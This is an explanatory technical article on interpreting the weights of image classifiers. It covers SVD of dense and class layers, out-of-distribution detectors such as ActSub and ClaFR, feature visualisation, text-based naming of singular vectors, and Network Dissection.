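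Most training also uses weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The sums then decay exponentially towards zero, at a rate that doesn't depend on the images. Kunin and colleagues confirmed this in the class layer of a VGG-16 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. At one of their settings, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.005, the formula implies that the sums halve about every 1400 steps. Strong momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next, made the sums oscillate around zero as they shrank.

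These results help to explain a finding in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025). The paper reports that in PyTorch's ResNet-50, and in many other networks, the direction p is almost perfectly aligned with the right singular vector of the smallest nonzero singular value. Before training, W scales the all-equal pattern by about 45σ, which is near the middle of the range of singular values for a random 1000 × 2048 matrix, about 14σ to 77σ. During training, weight decay shrinks all patterns equally, but the gradient can rebuild only those that contrast classes, so the all-equal pattern ends up with the smallest nonzero singular value.

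The alignment alone isn't conclusive. The formula for p divides by the singular values, so p would also line up with the last singular vector if the last singular value were tiny for some other reason. Summing each column of W is a more direct check. The conservation law also doesn't always hold, because optimisers such as Adam rescale each weight's gradient separately, which disrupts the cancellation, and some OOD methods add training losses that depend on the overall level of the logits.

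Centring should change little for a network trained in the ordinary way. But it takes almost no computation, and it protects against an artefact that would otherwise appear at the top of the ranking.

### Measuring how much of an image the class layer reads

A classifier assigns one of its classes to any image, even if the image belongs to none of them. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores each image and rejects those whose scores are too unusual. Researchers usually report two measures of its performance. AUC is the probability that the detector rates a random OOD image as more unusual than a random familiar one, so 50% is chance. The false-positive rate is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when it is set to accept 95% of familiar images, so lower is better and 95% is chance.

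Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, reasoned that an image from an unknown class could have a large null-space part and still produce an ordinary-looking output. Their score, NuSA, is the length of the row-space part divided by the length of the whole vector:

NuSA = ‖Ph‖ / ‖h‖, with P = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W

The matrix P projects *h* onto the row space. Cook and colleagues flagged images with a low score and also included the score in the training loss of a small dense network. They trained this network on some of the CIFAR-10 classes and used the others as outliers. Averaged over all 252 ways of choosing five known classes, NuSA beat several dedicated outlier detectors but lost to three others, including one based on nearest neighbours. The test was also easier than a real application because the small network received its features from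 a larger one trained on all ten classes.

*Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same score without changing the training. Its method, ClaFR, keeps the right singular vectors of the class layer with the largest singular values, enough to cover about 90% of the sum of all the singular values. It scales *h* to length one and measures how much of that length lies within the space these vectors span. If it kept every vector with a nonzero singular value, the score would equal the NuSA ratio.

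ClaFR needs only the weights, so it works when the training images are private. On a ResNet-50 and five sets of OOD images, its average false-positive rate was 41.8%, compared with 48.8% for the best of ten other methods. On MobileNetV2 it was 54.2%, compared with 56.2% for the next-best method. Results stayed strong for cut-offs between about 80% and 95%. Wang and colleagues trained their ResNet-50 with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space, so a standard ResNet-50 might give different results.

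### ActSub: two parts of the feature vector

NuSA and ClaFR measure only how long the ignored part of a feature vector is. ActSub, the method of Zöngür and colleagues, also uses the direction in which it points. It divides the right singular vectors of the class layer at a position *k*:

decisive part = (v₁·h) v₁ + … + (vₖ·h) vₖ

insignificant part = h − decisive part

The insignificant part contains the null space and the directions with small singular values, usually including p. Zöngür and colleagues choose *k* so that the two parts are as close to equal in length as possible, on average over the training images. The parts are perpendicular, so each has about half the squared length of a typical feature vector. Classification accuracy has already levelled off at this *k*, so the insignificant part adds little accuracy. A larger or smaller *k* made OOD detection worse.

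ActSub computes a separate score from each part:

- **Insignificant part.** The method compares its direction with those of a random 10% of the training images and averages the cosine similarities of the closest matches. An OOD image should have no close matches.
- **Decisive part.** The method applies "activation shaping", which prunes or rescales features according to which of them are largest, and computes an overall score from the resulting logits. Two images with the same logits can have different largest features because their insignificant parts differ. Removing that part first makes the shaping more consistent.

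To get the final score, Zöngür and colleagues multiply the two scores after raising the insignificant score to a power, which they tune on a separate set of OOD images.

On ResNet-50, the combination had an average false-positive rate of 15.1% over four out-of-distribution (OOD) collections, compared with 20.1% for SCALE, the shaping method it builds on. The rate was 44.3% with the insignificant part alone and 21.8% with the decisive part alone. The two parts failed on different images. On a collection of close-up textures, the insignificant part wrongly accepted 8.5% of the images, while the decisive part wrongly accepted 43.5%.

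Zöngür and colleagues also computed the cosine score from each part and from the whole vector to find out where the useful information is. "Near" OOD images resemble the training classes, and "far" ones differ from them more obviously. The table gives AUCs in per cent for ResNet-50.

| Part compared with the training images | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| decisive part | 70.2 | 76.3 |
| whole feature vector | 71.8 | 87.8 |
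| insignificant part | 67.5 | 92.7 |

For far OOD images, the insignificant half of the feature vector, which the classifier hardly needs, works better than the whole vector. It couldn't if it contained only noise unrelated to the image, so the features must hold information that the class layer doesn't use. A decomposition of W describes only what the layer does use. For near OOD images, the insignificant half is the weakest of the three, so its information seems to concern the general kind of image more than fine distinctions between objects.

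The result doesn't hold for every network. On MobileNetV2, the insignificant part alone had an average AUC of only 76.2% and a false-positive rate of 68.9%, worse than a simple score based on the logits (84.9% and 62.4%). On photos of places, it accepted 91.9% of the OOD images, hardly better than chance. It still did well on textures, where it accepted 17.3%, and the full method remained strong because the decisive part contributed most of the detection performance. MobileNetV2 has a much smaller guaranteed null space than ResNet-50, so its insignificant part has to include more directions that the classifier uses to some extent. This may contribute to the weak result, but the experiments don't isolate the cause.

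Zöngür and colleagues suggest that unused directions contain useful features because the loss has no influence along them, so the network keeps behaving there like a random network, and random networks are known to produce usable features. The loss doesn't directly affect *h* within the null space, but the same filters produce both parts of the feature vector, so training that improves the part the classifier uses also changes the part it ignores. The null space itself also moves as W changes. The ignored features may therefore be by-products of learning as much as remnants of the random initialization.

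### Energy scores and the smallest singular value

Many detectors, ActSub among them, use a quantity called the energy:

E = −log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_C))

Images with unusually high energy count as OOD. *FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, 2024) points out that two images have the same energy if their feature vectors differ only within the null space, however far apart the vectors are. Moving a feature vector a distance *d* perpendicular to the null space changes the logit vector by at least *d* times the smallest nonzero singular value. The change equals this minimum along the matching right singular vector, so if that singular value is small, the energy can hardly change there either.

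Raising every logit by 1 leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 1, so whether a direction counts as ignored depends on what one computes from the logits. The direction p has no effect on the classification, but it does affect an energy-based detector, though only weakly if its singular value is small.

Isaac-Medina and colleagues tested two main remedies on detectors that learn from artificial outliers. One adds a linear layer that reduces the number of features before the class layer. The other adds to the training loss a penalty that grows as the smallest singular value shrinks. On CIFAR-10, the VOS method had a false-positive rate of 33.3% with a 128-feature network. Reducing the features to 96 and adding the penalty lowered the rate to 25.5%, but reducing them to 10 without the penalty raised it to 37.2%. These comparisons use one random seed and the best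 of several penalty strengths, so they probably overstate the gains somewhat.

The penalty also made some results much worse. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, adding it to a pretrained network raised the false-positive rate from 40.0% to 65.9%. On CIFAR-100, combining it with a reduction from 512 to 100 features lowered classification accuracy from 75.6% to 31.8%.

The extra layer worked better by itself on the ImageNet subset, where reducing 512 features to 100 lowered the false-positive rate to 35.6%. Isaac-Medina and colleagues attribute this to the missing null space, since the new class layer is a square 100 × 100 matrix. But two consecutive linear layers amount to a single matrix, in this case 100 × 512, so the original features still have at least 412 dimensions that can't affect the energy, as many as before. The improvement must have come from how the narrower layer changed training.

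The penalty has a similar loophole. Adding the same vector to every row of W can raise the smallest singular value without changing any class probability, so a larger value doesn't necessarily mean that the layer distinguishes classes in more ways.

### Variation in the features and sensitivity of the weights

Other OOD detectors use principal component analysis (PCA) of the features to look for unusual directions. PCA finds the perpendicular directions along which the feature vectors of many images vary most, without using W. The SVD uses only W, not images, and finds the directions that the class layer amplifies most, so a direction can rank high in one and low in the other.

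In the original four-class example, suppose the images have a standard deviation of 10 along feature 3 and 1 along feature 1. PCA then ranks feature 3 above feature 1, while the SVD ranks feature 3 last. A feature's effect on the logits depends on its singular value times its standard deviation, which is 0.71 × 10 = 7.1 for feature 3 and 4 × 1 = 4 for feature 1. So a small singular value means that the classifier ignores a direction only if images also vary little along it. Rescaling the features changes both rankings.

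The difference is large in ResNet-50. Zöngür and colleagues found that p, which has no effect on the softmax output, overlaps with many high-variance directions, most of all with the one that has the highest variance. Discarding low-variance directions would keep much of p, whereas discarding directions with small singular values removes it early. They ran ActSub with four ways of splitting the features. For PCA, the 512 directions with the most variance form the decisive part. The table gives AUCs in per cent for near and far OOD images.

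| Basis for the split | Insignificant part (near / far) | Decisive part (near / far) | Both (near / far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 64.1 / 71.6 | 81.0 / 96.1 | 80.4 / 96.2 |
| PCA, with p moved to the insignificant part | 65.7 / 90.6 | 81.4 / 96.4 | 80.7 / 96.7 |
| exact null space | 66.4 / 92.2 | 81.7 / 96.4 | 80.0 / 96.8 |
| SVD with equal lengths | 67.5 / 92.7 | 84.9 / 93.6 | 84.2 / 97.0 |

Moving the single direction p out of the decisive part raised the insignificant part's far-OOD score by 19 points, while extending the null space to include directions with small singular values added only half a point. The exact null space therefore seems to contain most of the useful information in ResNet-50's insignificant part. The SVD's clearest advantage is in the decisive part, where removing the weak directions helped with near-OOD images but hurt with far-OOD ones.

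The two approaches would agree under complete neural collapse, because image features would then vary only along directions that affect W's output. Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023) build a detector on this idea in *NECO*. It measures the share of a feature vector's length that lies along the leading principal components, which is the NuSA ratio with a different subspace. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, they found that the average feature vector of OOD images became nearly perpendicular to the class averages as training went on. The high variance along p in ResNet-50 is another sign that this network is far from complete collapse.

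Unused information is less helpful for predicting a classifier's mistakes on its own classes. Shin and Kim took the part of the feature vector outside the 512 leading principal components and measured how typical it was of the predicted class. They combined this measure with the highest softmax probability, the usual measure of confidence. The combination ranked correct answers above wrong ones at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 test settings. But the gains could be very small, such as 0.42 and 0.08 points of AUC in two versions of ViT-B/16, since the softmax output already contained much of the features' information about errors.

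The amount of unused information also depends on the training data. According to *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), supervised training on images from a single domain can severely reduce the number of directions in which the features vary appreciably. In such a network, the null space of W may be as large as in ResNet-50, but the images' features would hardly vary within it.

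## Linking singular vectors to images and words

A right singular vector combines features that have no names, so researchers have to connect it to something outside the weight matrix, such as classes, images or words, to interpret it.

### From signals to a hierarchy of classes

Praggastis and colleagues start from the signal sᵢ(vᵢ·h), which measures how strongly an image drives component *i*. In a dense layer, each image has exactly one signal per singular vector. Their procedure then links vectors to classes:

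1. Run a sample of images through the network and compute all the signals in the layer.
2. Set a threshold at a high quantile of these signals. Only the top 5% of signals exceed a 95% quantile.
3. Call a vector significant for an image if its signal exceeds the threshold.
4. Call the vector significant for a class if it is significant for a large enough share of the class's images. The share must be above 50%, and Praggastis and colleagues mostly use 75%.
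5. Record the result as a hypergraph. An edge in an ordinary graph joins two nodes, but a hyperedge can join any number. Here the nodes are singular vectors, and each class is a hyperedge joining the vectors that are significant for it.

Vectors that are significant for exactly the same classes form a group. One group ranks above another if it covers all of the other's classes and at least one more. Praggastis and colleagues call this ordering a semantic hierarchy and take the higher groups to represent more general features.

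For example, suppose four images from each of three classes produce these signals:

| | Cat images | Dog images | Truck images |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 5, 4, 4, 3 | 4, 3, 3, 1 | −3, −3, −4, −5 |
| v₂ | 4, 3, 3, 1 | −2, −3, −3, −4 | 1, 0, 0, −1 |
| v₃ | 1, 0, 0, −1 | 1, 0, 0, −1 | 4, 4, 3, 1 |

With a threshold of 2 and a 75% majority, the significant vectors are v₁ and v₂ for cats, v₁ for dogs, and v₃ for trucks. Each class's significant vectors form its hyperedge. v₁ ranks above v₂ because it is significant for dogs as well as cats, while v₃ shares no class with either.

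The hierarchy depends on the threshold. At 3.5, v₁ is still significant for cats, but only one dog image in four passes, and v₂ and v₃ drop out. v₁ now appears to be a cat vector rather than an animal vector, though the network hasn't changed. Praggastis and colleagues suggest varying both settings to generate a family of hypergraphs. A ranking that holds across many settings deserves more trust than one that appears at a single setting.

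They also set negative signals aside because they found positive ones more informative, though they say negative ones deserve further study. This limitation matters because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. If the software had returned −v₁ and −u₁ instead of v₁ and u₁, the first row of the table would have the opposite signs. With the threshold still at 2, the first vector would be significant only for trucks, where it would be grouped with v₃, and dogs would disappear from the hypergraph. Treating vᵢ and −vᵢ as separate nodes, and computing the threshold from the signals of both, would solve this.

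A significant vector also doesn't necessarily help the network recognise a class. In a class layer, a vector with strong signals for cat images lowers the cat logit if uᵢ[cat] is negative. The outputs of a hidden dense layer don't correspond to classes, so uᵢ has no cat entry to check there.

### The evidence from a dense layer

The paper's only hierarchy for a dense layer comes from a small MNIST network with two convolutional and two dense layers. Praggastis and colleagues analysed the first dense layer, which is hidden, using 50 test images per digit, a 95% quantile and a 75% majority. They then optimised images to produce strong signals. The images for the two largest singular values contained recognisable shapes, including an S-curve and a figure eight.

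*DeepDataProfiler* (Praggastis, Brown and colleagues, 2022) gives singular values for 12 vectors in this hierarchy. Nine are the largest in the layer, from 5.27 down to 2.7, and the other three are between 1.6 and 1.73. The procedure favours large singular values because it applies one threshold to the whole layer and the signal includes the factor sᵢ. The vector with the largest singular value can pass the threshold with an inner product less than a third as large as the vector with the smallest of the 12 needs.

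The settings also limit how many classes a vector can be significant for. If the quantile comes from the same 500 test images, an average of 25 images per vector can pass it. A vector needs 38 of a digit's 50 images to pass to be significant for that digit, so the average vector can be significant for at most 0.66 digits. Most of the sparsity in such a hypergraph would therefore appear regardless of what the network had learned.

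The S-curve and the figure eight are plausible parts of digits, but they are weak evidence that singular vectors are the right directions to look at. Praggastis and colleagues cite work by Szegedy and co-workers in which many different directions in a hidden layer seemed meaningful. Optimising images for random directions in the same layer would show whether those also produce curves and loops. Removing the top two components and measuring which digits the network then misclassifies would test whether classification depends on them. The paper's other examples are convolutional layers.

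Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has publicly released DeepDataProfiler, the Python library behind this work. It includes notebooks for building the hypergraphs and images. The project report rates the software between levels 3 and 4 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, roughly between a proof of concept and a laboratory test. In the project's first year, the team traced influential neurons from layer to layer and drew them as graphs. These graphs separated the classes well, but their topology didn't explain the network's decisions as the team had hoped, so the team turned to singular vectors.

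The team also applied the library to a network that infers from electron-microscope images how a uranium compound was made. One singular vector in a convolutional layer responded to the empty space in images of one class. Specialists had already suspected that this feature mattered, but Praggastis and colleagues expect it to fail on real samples, which are likely to be more dispersed. The vector therefore helped to find a possible shortcut, which is more useful than finding a recognisable shape.

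### Optimised images

There are two ways to find a picture for a singular vector. One is to retrieve the real images with the strongest signals. The other, called feature visualisation, starts from random pixels, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the signal, changes the pixels so that the signal rises, and repeats this many times. Both look for

x* = the image x with the largest sᵢ vᵢ·h(x)

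but retrieval considers only the images in a collection. The factor sᵢ doesn't affect which image wins. Replacing vᵢ with −vᵢ gives a picture of the vector's other end.

*Probing the Probes* (2025) applies feature visualisation to directions in feature space instead of single neurons. Optimising an image without constraints often produces fine-grained artefacts like those in adversarial examples, which are images altered to make a network misclassify them. Randomly transforming the image after each step keeps it closer to natural images. The results can still be hard to interpret, but they show exaggerated features of the target concepts, such as cars and horses.

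Optimised images can also produce much stronger responses than any real image. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), an image optimised for a model of brain activity raised the predicted response of a face-selective brain region to about four times its level for a photograph of a face. As the paper points out, this doesn't mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense.

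Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed how much such images can misrepresent a network's normal behaviour. They gave Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier, a small circuit that detects whether the input is a natural image or an optimised one. A unit could then respond to feathers in natural images while its optimised image showed a doughnut. They did this for the whole last layer, and accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, they made all 512 units of one layer produce nearly identical images without losing accuracy.

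Because few people would deliberately manipulate their own network like this, Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified Inception-V1. They optimised an image for each class and compared the activations it caused in every layer with those of natural images of the class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two natural images of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between images of different classes. The score stayed near 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose in the last third, where a network's dense layers are. However, an optimised image can produce similar features in late layers through different processing in earlier ones.

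They also proved that the images that activate a unit most and least reveal little about the rest of its behaviour. For any rule that predicts a unit's response to new images from these two extremes, there is a unit with the same extremes for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range of responses. In the worst case, the rule therefore does no better than always guessing the midpoint. Even when a unit computes only a weighted sum of pixels, the image that activates it most reveals only the sign of each weight, because pixels with positive weights are at their maximum and those with negative weights are at their minimum.

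Singular vectors avoid part of this problem because the signal is a known linear function of *h*. The mapping from pixels to *h* through the earlier layers remains unknown, and an optimised image shows only one extreme of it. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using such images for exploration, not for confirming a hypothesis, and combining them with real images, though they note that real images can be manipulated too.

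Later methods have made the images much easier to recognise. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, don't maximise a response. They adjust the image until its features in several layers have the same distribution as those of real reference images. They compared this with three older methods by making class images for ResNet-50 and asking both ResNet-50 and CLIP to classify them:

| Method | Recognised by ResNet-50 (%) | Recognised by CLIP (%) |
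|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3 | 6.7 |
| MACO | 29.4 | 12.9 |
| DeepInversion | 100.0 | 29.9 |
| VITAL | 99.9 | 66.6 |
| real images | – | 69.1 |

With the first two methods, ResNet-50 misclassified most of the images meant to show its own classes. The 58 participants in a user study also found VITAL's images easier to interpret. VITAL can handle directions that combine several neurons, so it should work for singular vectors. But it makes the picture resemble reference images, which for a hidden neuron are the images that activate it most. A realistic picture therefore partly summarizes those images and is less likely to reveal that a vector responds to something unexpected.

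### Real images

Retrieving real images avoids artificial patterns, but every direction, including the random components in a trained layer, has some image that produces the strongest signal. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) criticises methods that name neurons from their strongest images because they ignore the possibility that a neuron has no well-defined function. If a singular vector's nine strongest images all show dogs, one should also check whether most other dog images produce strong signals along that vector and whether a random direction would give similar results.

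People can help check an interpretation. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) measures how closely participants agree when they independently describe what a feature responds to. Low agreement suggests that the feature is ambiguous. A harder test is whether people can use a visualisation to predict the network's behaviour. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment in which 174 people saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and tried to choose the one that would activate a unit more. Their success depended on both the visualisation method and the network, so results from one network may not apply to another. Either test would work for singular vectors, with random directions as a control.

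### Naming vectors without looking at images

Words are easier to compare and search than pictures. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) introduced SITH, a method for naming singular vectors directly from the weights of CLIP's image encoder, a transformer.

A transformer's attention heads move information between parts of an image. SITH decomposes the matrix in each head that determines which information moves. When the matrix's rows correspond to outputs, its left singular vectors are the directions the head writes to. (Gentile and colleagues use the transpose and call them right singular vectors.) Each head has 64 components, and the last four layers have 16 heads each, so there are 4096 vectors to name.

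CLIP's final projection maps these output directions into the space that images and texts share. There, SITH approximates each vector by a weighted sum of text embeddings, with no negative weights. The candidate words and phrases come from ConceptNet, a database of more than 1.3 million concepts. SITH first picks the concept closest to the vector, then adds concepts one at a time to match the part still unexplained, favoring those that resemble the concepts already chosen. It recalculates all the weights after each choice.

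With five concepts per vector, one vector was described as "pink red", "red telephone", "red and white factors", "scarlet reds" and "red background". Another was described by a mixture of winter phrases. Taking the five nearest concepts gives coherent lists that reconstruct the vector poorly. Dropping the preference for similar concepts improves the reconstruction but makes the lists more disjointed. Even 50 concepts didn't reconstruct every vector perfectly. Gentile and colleagues suspect that some vectors partly encode noise or other content that has no name. Still, replacing the last layer's vectors with their reconstructions hardly changed CLIP's accuracy.

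The best evidence for the names comes from removing components. On Waterbirds, a test with birds in front of the wrong kind of background, a language model picked out vectors whose words described backgrounds or locations, and Gentile and colleagues set their singular values to zero:

| Change to CLIP | Overall accuracy (%) | Accuracy on the worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| random components removed | 72.0 | 45.1 |
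| whole heads removed | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| background components removed | 82.7 | 70.6 |

The names must therefore describe something about what these components do. But removing whole heads, which an earlier method had labelled using images, gave most of the same benefit, so dividing the heads further into singular vectors added only a little here. Other edits had smaller effects. Rescaling components by their relevance to a classification task raised accuracy by at most 1 point on three data sets.

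The method uses some information from images, although Gentile and colleagues call it data-free. CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in separate regions, so the method subtracts the average of each kind, and the image average comes from about 12 million pictures. The words also describe only one direction of each vector, because the weights can't be negative. Naming −vᵢ as well would cover the opposite direction.

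### What an ordinary classifier would need

SITH works because CLIP is trained to place images and their captions close together in a shared space. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels uses no captions, so its 2048 features are not in the same space as text embeddings, and one must first learn a mapping between the two.

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, found that a simple one is often enough. They passed the same ImageNet images through an ordinary classifier and through CLIP, then fitted a linear map with an offset:

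CLIP embedding ≈ A h + a

They used the map to translate the class-layer rows of three ImageNet models and had a language model turn the results into captions. In a human study, the captions described the right class in over 92% of cases. But the map doesn't capture everything. On a data set with labelled attributes, similarity to an attribute's name predicted with an AUC of 0.8 whether an image had that attribute.

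For singular vectors, the map's offset *a* should be left out, because a singular vector is a direction rather than the feature vector of an image. Moving *h* by an amount *t* along vᵢ changes the translated embedding by t A vᵢ, since *a* cancels. One can then compare A vᵢ with text embeddings, as SITH does. However, fitting the map requires images, so this approach loses SITH's main advantage.

The translation also loses information. The version of CLIP that Moayeri and colleagues use has 512 dimensions, while ResNet-50's class layer can respond to up to 1000. If it uses all 1000, the map sends at least 488 of them to zero. Some singular vectors may lie mostly in this lost part, and their names would then describe only the small part that is kept. The fitted map is also unreliable along directions in which the training images hardly vary.

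Another problem is that the map learns what tends to appear in images, whether or not the classifier uses it. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) gives the example of a cat picture that Moayeri and colleagues' method explains with the word "cushions". The paper's method, TEXTER, finds the six neurons that contribute most to the prediction, optimises an image for them and translates that image's features instead. For the same picture, it returns "whisker spots".

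This reintroduces the weaknesses of optimised images. In TEXTER's validation, the optimised images had a top-1 accuracy of 92% for ResNet-50 but only 11% for a vision transformer. Yamauchi and colleagues raised the second figure by adding a network that separates the features into sparser ones. The method also chooses from about 130 descriptions that language models wrote for the predicted class and image, so even a wrong explanation is likely to sound plausible. A fixed vocabulary like ConceptNet would make a stricter test.

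In a class layer, the class names can be used to check the translation. Since vᵢ = Wᵀuᵢ / sᵢ, the translated vector A vᵢ is a weighted sum of the translated class rows, with weights proportional to the entries of uᵢ. If uᵢ contrasts dogs with trucks, the words for one end should relate to dogs and those for the other end to trucks. A mismatch is probably due to the lost dimensions or a poor fit. Even when the words match, they may add little to the list of class names, unless they describe something the classes share, such as fur or wheels.

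A hidden dense layer has no class names to check against, so naming its vectors would rely on the translation alone. Its features may also be harder to translate. Even within CLIP, reconstructions get worse in earlier layers, which Gentile and colleagues attribute partly to lower-level features that ConceptNet's vocabulary describes poorly. For such a layer, removing a named component and checking whether accuracy falls on the classes the name suggests would be a better test than how sensible the name sounds.

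## How this differs from analysing convolutional filters

Much of the research on what image classifiers learn examines convolutional filters rather than dense layers. A researcher takes one filter, finds the parts of images that make its channel respond most strongly, and gives it a label such as "wheel" or "grass". The SVD instead identifies combinations of features that the weights act on as a unit. The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about what a network has learned. They can be compared directly because the SVD can also be applied to convolutional layers.

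### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the naming of channels. They assembled a collection called Broden, whose images carry labels for 1197 visual concepts, from colours and textures to parts, objects and whole scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, so a photo of a cat records which pixels belong to the cat and which of those belong to a leg. For each channel, the method works as follows:

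1. Run all the Broden images through the network and record the channel's response at every position.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these responses exceed.
3. Enlarge each grid of responses to the size of the labelled image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. For each concept, compare the marked pixels with the labelled ones. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one.
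5. Call the channel a detector for the concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, use the one with the highest score.

Suppose a channel marks 500 pixels, a concept covers 1000, and 100 pixels are in both sets. The IoU is 100/1400 = 0.07, which is high enough for the channel to get the concept's label. The cut-off is low because each channel marks few pixels. If a concept covers 5% of the image area, a channel that marks 0.5% of the area, all of it inside the concept, scores only 0.1. A channel that marks the same area at random scores about 0.005.

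Bau and colleagues summarise a layer by counting its unique detectors, the different concepts that at least one channel detects. Colours and textures dominate in AlexNet's first two convolutional layers, while objects and parts are more common in the fifth, which is the last. Among the networks they compared, ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Training on scenes produced more unique detectors than training on ImageNet's objects, perhaps because recognising a scene such as a kitchen involves recognising several objects.

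The automatic labels are imperfect. In an AlexNet trained on scenes, human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for interpretable channels in the last convolutional layer, but only 37% in the first. They accepted 91% of labels written by people for the last layer and 82% for the first. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) report in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* that 114 of the 194 interpretable channels in the last layer detected objects, while 36 of the 57 in the first detected colours. A single label can also hide part of what a channel does. One GoogLeNet channel responded to both horses and dogs, and another to white ellipsoids and jets. A channel that consistently detects something outside Broden's vocabulary gets no label.

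### Channels and components compared

| | Network Dissection | SVD of a dense layer |
|---|---|---|
| Unit studied | one channel, the output of one filter | one component, which links a combination of features to a combination of outputs |
| Data needed | images with pixel-level concept labels | weights alone for the decomposition, images or a text model to interpret the features |
| Spatial information | a map of where the channel responds | separate weights for each position in VGG-16's first dense layer, none in ResNet-50's class layer |
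| Link to classes | indirect, through later layers | direct in a class layer, indirect in a hidden one |
| Features spread over many units | likely to be missed | can appear as one component if the weights treat them as a unit |

Network Dissection measures how a channel responds to images. That response depends on all the layers before the channel but not on those after it, so a channel can get a convincing label even if it has no effect on later layers.

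Connecting filters to classes takes an extra step. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) describes how the channels of a scene classifier break each scene down into the visual concepts that matter for it. Switching channels off is one way to test such a connection. Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues did this in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), using a small network with three convolutional layers and 84.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. For each class, they chose 100 images that the network classified correctly and silenced the eight filters most selective for that class. Accuracy on these images fell from 100% to 61.7%, while silencing eight random filters lowered it by only 3.6 points.

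Silencing three selective filters caused a loss 11.2 points greater than silencing three random ones. The difference was 25.3 points for five filters and 34.7 for eight. The information about a class was therefore spread over several filters, and some filters carried information about more than one class. One filter in the third layer had a selectivity of 0.92 for dogs and 0.31 for cats. (The formula that Chouman and colleagues give for selectivity yields only one number per filter, so these values must come from a variant of it.) Early in the project, amplifying filters associated with cats sometimes increased the network's confidence in the dog class. Chouman and colleagues solved this by using only filters whose strongest class was the intended one.

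The SVD of a class layer can separate such shared features. In the four-class example, one component covered what cats and dogs have in common and another covered what distinguishes them.

Dense layers may also affect the interpretability of the filters before them. Bau and colleagues removed AlexNet's hidden dense layers, tripled the channels in its last convolutional layer to 768 and connected the channel averages directly to the classes. Accuracy fell by only half a percentage point, and many more concept detectors appeared. Because they made both changes together, we can't tell whether the extra width or the removal of the dense layers was responsible. Widening the layer further, to 1024 or 2048 channels, added few new concepts.

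### The dispute over directions

Choosing between channels and components raises the question of whether single units are special. A layer with 256 channels represents each position in an image as a point in 256 dimensions. The channels are the axes of that space, but any other set of 256 perpendicular directions could also serve as axes.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, concluded that individual units are no more meaningful than random combinations of units. They collected the images that produced the strongest responses from units in a digit classifier and in AlexNet, then did the same for random combinations of units. The images for the combinations seemed to have as much in common as those for the individual units. If so, the meaning is in the space of activations as a whole, and naming individual units is somewhat arbitrary.

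Bau and colleagues tested this idea by counting unique detectors before and after a rotation. They took the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes and applied a random rotation Q to its 256 channels. This replaces the list of responses f(x) at each position with Q f(x), so each new "channel" is a random mixture of all the old ones. The rotation loses no information, because a network that undoes it and then continues as before gives the same predictions. Yet the rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. Partial rotations also reduced the count, and larger ones reduced it more.

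The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different tests. Szegedy and colleagues judged by eye whether the images that activated a direction most strongly had something in common, and people readily find similarities in a small set of images. Network Dissection tests whether a direction picks out the right pixels for a concept from a fixed list, across a large collection of images, so a random direction could pass the first test and fail this one.

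Bau and colleagues have the stronger evidence that units are better than random directions, but this doesn't show that units are better than singular vectors. In 256 dimensions, the squared cosine between a random direction and a fixed one averages 1/256. Even the closest of 256 random perpendicular directions typically has a cosine of only about 0.2 with the fixed direction. A random rotation would therefore almost certainly miss a meaningful direction, whether or not the SVD could find it.

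The result of Szegedy and colleagues doesn't support singular vectors either, since it makes a convincing set of images weak evidence for any direction.

A direct test would run Network Dissection on channels, singular vectors and random directions in the same layer. ResNet-50 is well suited to this, because its class layer receives the average of each channel. If a(p) is the list of 2048 channel values at position *p*, then

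vᵢ·h = average over all positions of vᵢ·a(p)

The numbers vᵢ·a(p) map where in the image the signal for component *i* comes from, and one can compare this map with Broden's labels as one would a channel's activation map. The test should cover both vᵢ and −vᵢ, and it should treat random-looking components separately, since they would probably score no better than a random rotation. The comparison is harder in AlexNet because the first dense layer's singular vectors mix positions as well as channels. That layer has 9216 inputs, one for each channel at each of 36 positions.

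Chouman and colleagues' experiment leaves this question open too. It shows that a few well-chosen filters affect predictions far more than random filters do, but it doesn't compare the well-chosen filters with combinations of filters.

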